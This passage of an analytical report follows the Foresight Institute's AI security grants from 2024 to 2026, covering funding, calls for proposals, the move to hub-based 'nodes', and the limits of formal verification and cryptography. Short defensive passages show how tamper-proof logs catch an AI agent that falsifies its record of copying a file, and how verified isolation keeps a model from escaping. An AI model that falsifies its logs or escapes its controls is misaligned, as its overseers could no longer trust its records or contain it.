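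The donations Foresight held for AI safety at the end of 2024 would have covered only a quarter to a third of one year of grants at that rate. Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) also list $4,667,715 in net assets that donors had not restricted. Without new gifts, Foresight would have had to spend 66% to 87% of that sum on AI safety grants in a single year, and it also had to pay for staff and other programmes.

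### What Foresight asked for

The Foresight Institute's January call for proposals largely repeated its November list, including least authority and systems inspired by seL4. The institute called the area "Security Technologies for Securing (AI) Systems", but by May it had changed "(AI) Systems" to "AI-Relevant Systems". The new guidelines, Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), allowed projects to secure critical infrastructure as well as advanced AI.

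A fuller call followed that no longer named seL4 or least authority. In it, the Foresight Institute argued that defenders who rely on human effort and piecemeal fixes can't keep up with attackers who use AI. It wanted to use AI to defend civilisation as a whole, starting with the most advanced AI systems and with nuclear, energy and other critical infrastructure.

The control software of a power station isn't an AI system, so this widened the scope. The change fits the older argument by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, who expected released AGIs to attack whatever software they could reach. But a project could now qualify without helping to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Even the larger budget was tiny for the wider task.

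The call had three lines of work. One was AI-aided vulnerability discovery and red-teaming, for which Foresight wanted tools that look for weaknesses in software and models. Such a tool might read the code of a server that runs a language model, identify a place where an overlong request could spill into memory reserved for something else, try the request on a test copy and report the crash. The developer can then fix the flaw before a thief, or the model itself, finds it. The tool works just as well for attackers, so its value for defence depends on whether defenders run it first and how fast they fix the flaws it finds. Foresight's guidelines let grantees keep parts of a project confidential but had no rule for handling newly discovered flaws.

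The line on provably secure architectures and privacy-enhancing cryptography covered making secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs more efficient, so that outsiders could audit a model without taking a copy. It also covered differential privacy, a way of learning from a set of records while hiding whether any one person is in it. Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer, so that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the data's owner picks.

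With ε at 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an answer that had a 10% chance of coming up without a patient's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. The protection weakens with each further answer about the same records, and ten such answers allow a factor of up to e, or about 2.7. A hospital could let a developer train a model under such a limit. The model would reveal little about any one patient but would usually be somewhat less accurate.

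Under the same heading, Foresight asked for AI tools that would make formal verification practical for real software. If an operating system were proven to keep its programs isolated from each other, a model running on it could not break out through any flaw the specification covers.

For the line on decentralised computing, Foresight wanted secure enclaves with secure boot and tamper-proof logs. With secure boot, a chip runs the first piece of software only if it carries a valid signature. That piece then checks the next, and so on up to the operating system, so an intruder can't replace one of them unnoticed. An operator can make a log hard to falsify by storing with each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If an AI agent alters its record of copying a file, the fingerprint stored with the next entry no longer matches. The agent could recalculate all the later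 fingerprints, so someone outside has to hold a copy of a recent one.

Foresight also wanted to support computing hubs that communities or individuals own. Their main purpose is to keep a few companies from controlling AI, which is a different threat from theft or escape.

### The terms and the track record

Grants would still typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, and deadlines stayed quarterly. Foresight's staff read each proposal first and sent the stronger ones to technical advisers. In January, Foresight had promised at least three advisers and a fifteen-minute interview for every proposal that passed the first check. By May, it no longer specified the number of advisers and said only that it might hold an interview.

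A grant could cover overheads of up to 10% of a project's direct research costs. Grantees had to report twice a year on their spending and their progress against agreed milestones. Foresight could pay larger grants in instalments and withhold later payments if a project fell behind. The reports would be the best evidence of what the grants achieved, but Foresight doesn't appear to publish them. Grantees could ask to stay off its website, which may explain some of the gaps in its list.

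Foresight favoured projects that could reach concrete milestones within one to three years, and it excluded general research on AI alignment.

As examples of past work, Foresight cited Tramèr's threat models, the tests of models' hacking skills, the security course and the incident database. None of these was a formal verification project or built cryptographic tools or decentralised computing. The hacking tests come closest to AI-aided vulnerability discovery, but they measure how well a model attacks and don't help anyone repair software. OpenMined's work with secure enclaves would have suited the call better than any of them, but Foresight left it out. The call was mostly a plan for new kinds of work that Foresight had little experience of funding.

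Other funders operated on a similar or larger scale. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, gave more than $5 million to eleven projects in 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The total was about what Foresight hoped to give in a year, but the average award was more than $450,000. At least three of the projects concerned cybersecurity. For example, the University of Illinois was to assess the risks from AI agents that can operate computers, and Morgan State University was to compare how well people do security work with and without AI tools. Those projects measure risks and abilities, as Apart's benchmark did, whereas Foresight mainly sought new defences.

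Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* describes plans to spend a comparable sum, $2 million to $10 million, on hardware alone. The devices could protect model weights, enforce export controls and check compliance with international agreements on AI.

### From open grants to hubs

In autumn 2025 the Foresight Institute added a notice to its call for proposals, saying that it was shifting the programme's focus and would fund "only a small number of exceptional projects" in the round that closed in September. It said that decisions might take longer than usual and that it might consider other strong projects later. The same page still advertised funding of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year.

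At most two rounds, in March and June, ran on the advertised scale. If Foresight had spread its target evenly over the year, it would have paid out $2.25 million to $2.75 million in those rounds across all four areas. Its actual spending is unknown because the latest tax return and audit it has posted are for 2024.

Foresight announced the replacement that November in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. Each "node" is a hub that combines grants with office space, events and computing power. Foresight said it was launching the nodes because computing power, talent and decisions about AI risked ending up in a few hands, which would harm both innovation and safety. It planned to keep largely the same focus areas but to favour projects that use AI as their main tool and applicants who would participate actively in a hub. It would give money alone only in exceptional cases.

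These are reasons for opening hubs, but they don't explain why Foresight cut back the 2025 programme before the year ended, or why its yearly budget then fell to about $3 million.

Foresight Institute's launch post, *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, divided the new programme into seven areas, two of which continued the work on security. "AI for Security" covered defence systems in which AI finds flaws, writes formal proofs and repairs infrastructure with little human help. "Private AI" took over the work on secure enclaves and methods for handling sensitive data. The other five areas were cooperation among AI systems, tools for science and forecasting, brain technology, longevity and molecular nanotechnology. By autumn 2026 Foresight had reorganised the programme again.

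| | 2025 calls | First half of 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly total | $4.5–5.5 million | About $3 million | Not stated |
| Typical grant | $10,000 to over $300,000 | $10,000–100,000 | $30,000–100,000 |
| Place of security | One area of four | Two areas of seven | No area of its own |
| Open source | No general rule | Preferred | Required |

The figures for early 2026 come from Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. If the funding had been split evenly among the areas, the two security areas would have received about $860,000 a year together, at least a fifth less than what an even split of the 2025 target would have given security. The real drop may have been smaller, since Foresight gave larger grants in the areas closest to AI safety.

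The lower ceiling probably mattered more than the smaller total. In San Francisco, $100,000 pays an experienced security engineer for well under a year. A university group outside the two cities, such as Tramèr's in Zurich, can't easily move to a hub. Free offices and computing power partly offset this, but mainly for small teams that can relocate.

The new programme's funders include Protocol Labs, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital sits on Foresight's board. Foresight also raises money for its general costs. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz on grants, recommended $820,000 for Foresight's general support and listed another $293,000 separately. It had recommended $175,000 the year before.

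In the same 2026 round, the fund recommended about $2 million for three projects close to Foresight's old security area. It recommended $598,000 for TamperSec, which works on hardware to protect model weights; $1,174,000 for Trustless TEE (TEE is another term for a secure enclave); and $207,000 for James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification. The $2 million total is about two-thirds of what Foresight planned to spend in a year on all seven of its areas.

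### Who received money for security

By autumn 2026, Foresight's list of people it had previously funded was much longer. The version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* for the October deadline includes several security researchers who were not on the late 2025 list. They include Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, whose group develops seL4; Mayank Varia of Boston University's cybersecurity centre; and Lisa Thiergart of the Security Level 5 Task Force.

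Heiser may be the first person Foresight funded for formal verification through these grants, which would partly fill the gap in the track record. But the list omits each award's project, amount and year, which could be 2025 or 2026. The page also names current grantees at the hubs without describing their work, so readers can't tell which of them, if any, work on security.

The list of grantees also includes Mark Miller, a Foresight senior fellow who helped develop the case for the security area. Foresight's terms require successful applicants to confirm any such connections to Foresight, but it hasn't published how it handled his.

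### Where the security work went

The October 2026 programme has three calls: local computing, coordination and accountability, and AI for biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Decentralised computing, the last of the three lines in 2025, now has its own call.

Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* argues that researchers who rent computing power may expose their data, face rising prices or lose access altogether. According to Foresight, five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. The institute wants a cluster of machines that an ordinary person could set up at home, and suggests that owners could cover the cost by selling spare capacity.

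Owning the machine removes the cloud company as a possible source of leaks. But the owner has to install updates, control access and notice intruders, which cloud companies employ specialists to do. Selling capacity to strangers also gives attackers another way in. The clusters would run open models, whose weights anyone can download, so security here means protecting users' data and their access to AI rather than keeping the weights secret. Foresight concedes that open computing can be dangerous in some ways, and one danger is that nobody may be able to stop a user from removing a model's safeguards.

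The new programme still covers verification, but as part of a broader topic. Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability* invites work on AI agents that monitor one another and on "scalable verification and proof techniques". It also considers boundaries, the subject of the workshop Foresight funded earlier, as a basis for cooperation, since agents that can't agree on common goals might still agree on which boundaries to respect.

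The same call includes AI insurance. An insurer would have to judge a developer's security practices and past incidents before setting a price, which would reward developers for protecting their systems. This would require inside information, so Foresight asks for ways to share it with insurers without leaking the developer's secrets, much as OpenMined's enclaves protect test questions and weights. Foresight recognises that the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer can pay.

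AI-aided vulnerability discovery no longer has its own heading. A project on it might still fit under another, but the grantee would have to release all code, data and outputs. Apart had kept some of its exercises private for fear of misuse, and there would be stronger reason to withhold a tool that finds unknown flaws in critical software. Foresight had allowed exceptions for cases like this earlier in the year.

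### Whether AI makes verification practical

The 2025 call rested partly on the premise that AI would make formal verification affordable. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

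Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains why formalizing proofs used to be so slow. A Lean proof must spell out every step, even those that human authors skip as obvious, and it can build only on the small part of mathematics that someone has already formalized. Verifying software requires the same kind of labour. If AI can do that work for a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, the effort of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to leave important software unverified.

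Proofs about software have other difficulties, though. Mathematicians already agreed on what the classification theorem states, but developers have to write a program's specification themselves, and they can leave things out. A correct proof that only approved staff can read the file containing a model's weights doesn't protect a backup copy that the specification never mentioned. Developers also keep changing their programs, and each change can require new proofs.

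Hardware adds a further problem, because a proof for one processor design doesn't automatically cover another. Heiser's group, Trustworthy Systems, proved that an attack on an untrusted part of a system running seL4, such as an entertainment system, can't compromise the critical parts. It first proved this for 32-bit Arm processors and later had to establish it separately for RISC-V.

Even then, one program may obtain another's secrets from timing. Suppose two programs share a small, fast store of recently used data. When the first program uses its secret key, it pushes some of the second program's data out of the store. The second program can detect which of its own reads have become slow and use that to work out parts of the key, without touching memory it isn't allowed to read. The seL4 researchers call their defence "time protection". Trustworthy Systems reported that Rob Sison gave an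 update on verifying it at their summit in September 2026, so the work was apparently still under way.

Foresight's premise was therefore right about writing proofs, but specifications and hardware remain hard. Axiom published its result five days before the deadline for a Foresight programme that no longer had a separate line for verifying software.

### Whether the cryptography will hold

The call also relied on cryptography. Duettmann's point that a formally secure system withstands even a highly intelligent attacker holds less firmly there, because most proofs in cryptography are conditional. They show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. A more intelligent attacker, human or AI, might find an efficient solution, and every tool that depended on that problem would then lose its protection.

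Some methods do not depend on unproven mathematical assumptions. When three colleagues split their salaries into random numbers to find the average, none of them can work out another's salary from the numbers and totals they see, however good they are at mathematics. But if they send those numbers over the internet, they usually rely on ordinary encryption, which does depend on such assumptions. So do the signed reports from secure enclaves and most practical zero-knowledge proofs. Developers can often replace a broken algorithm in software, but a signing method built into a chip may be impossible to change without replacing the chip.
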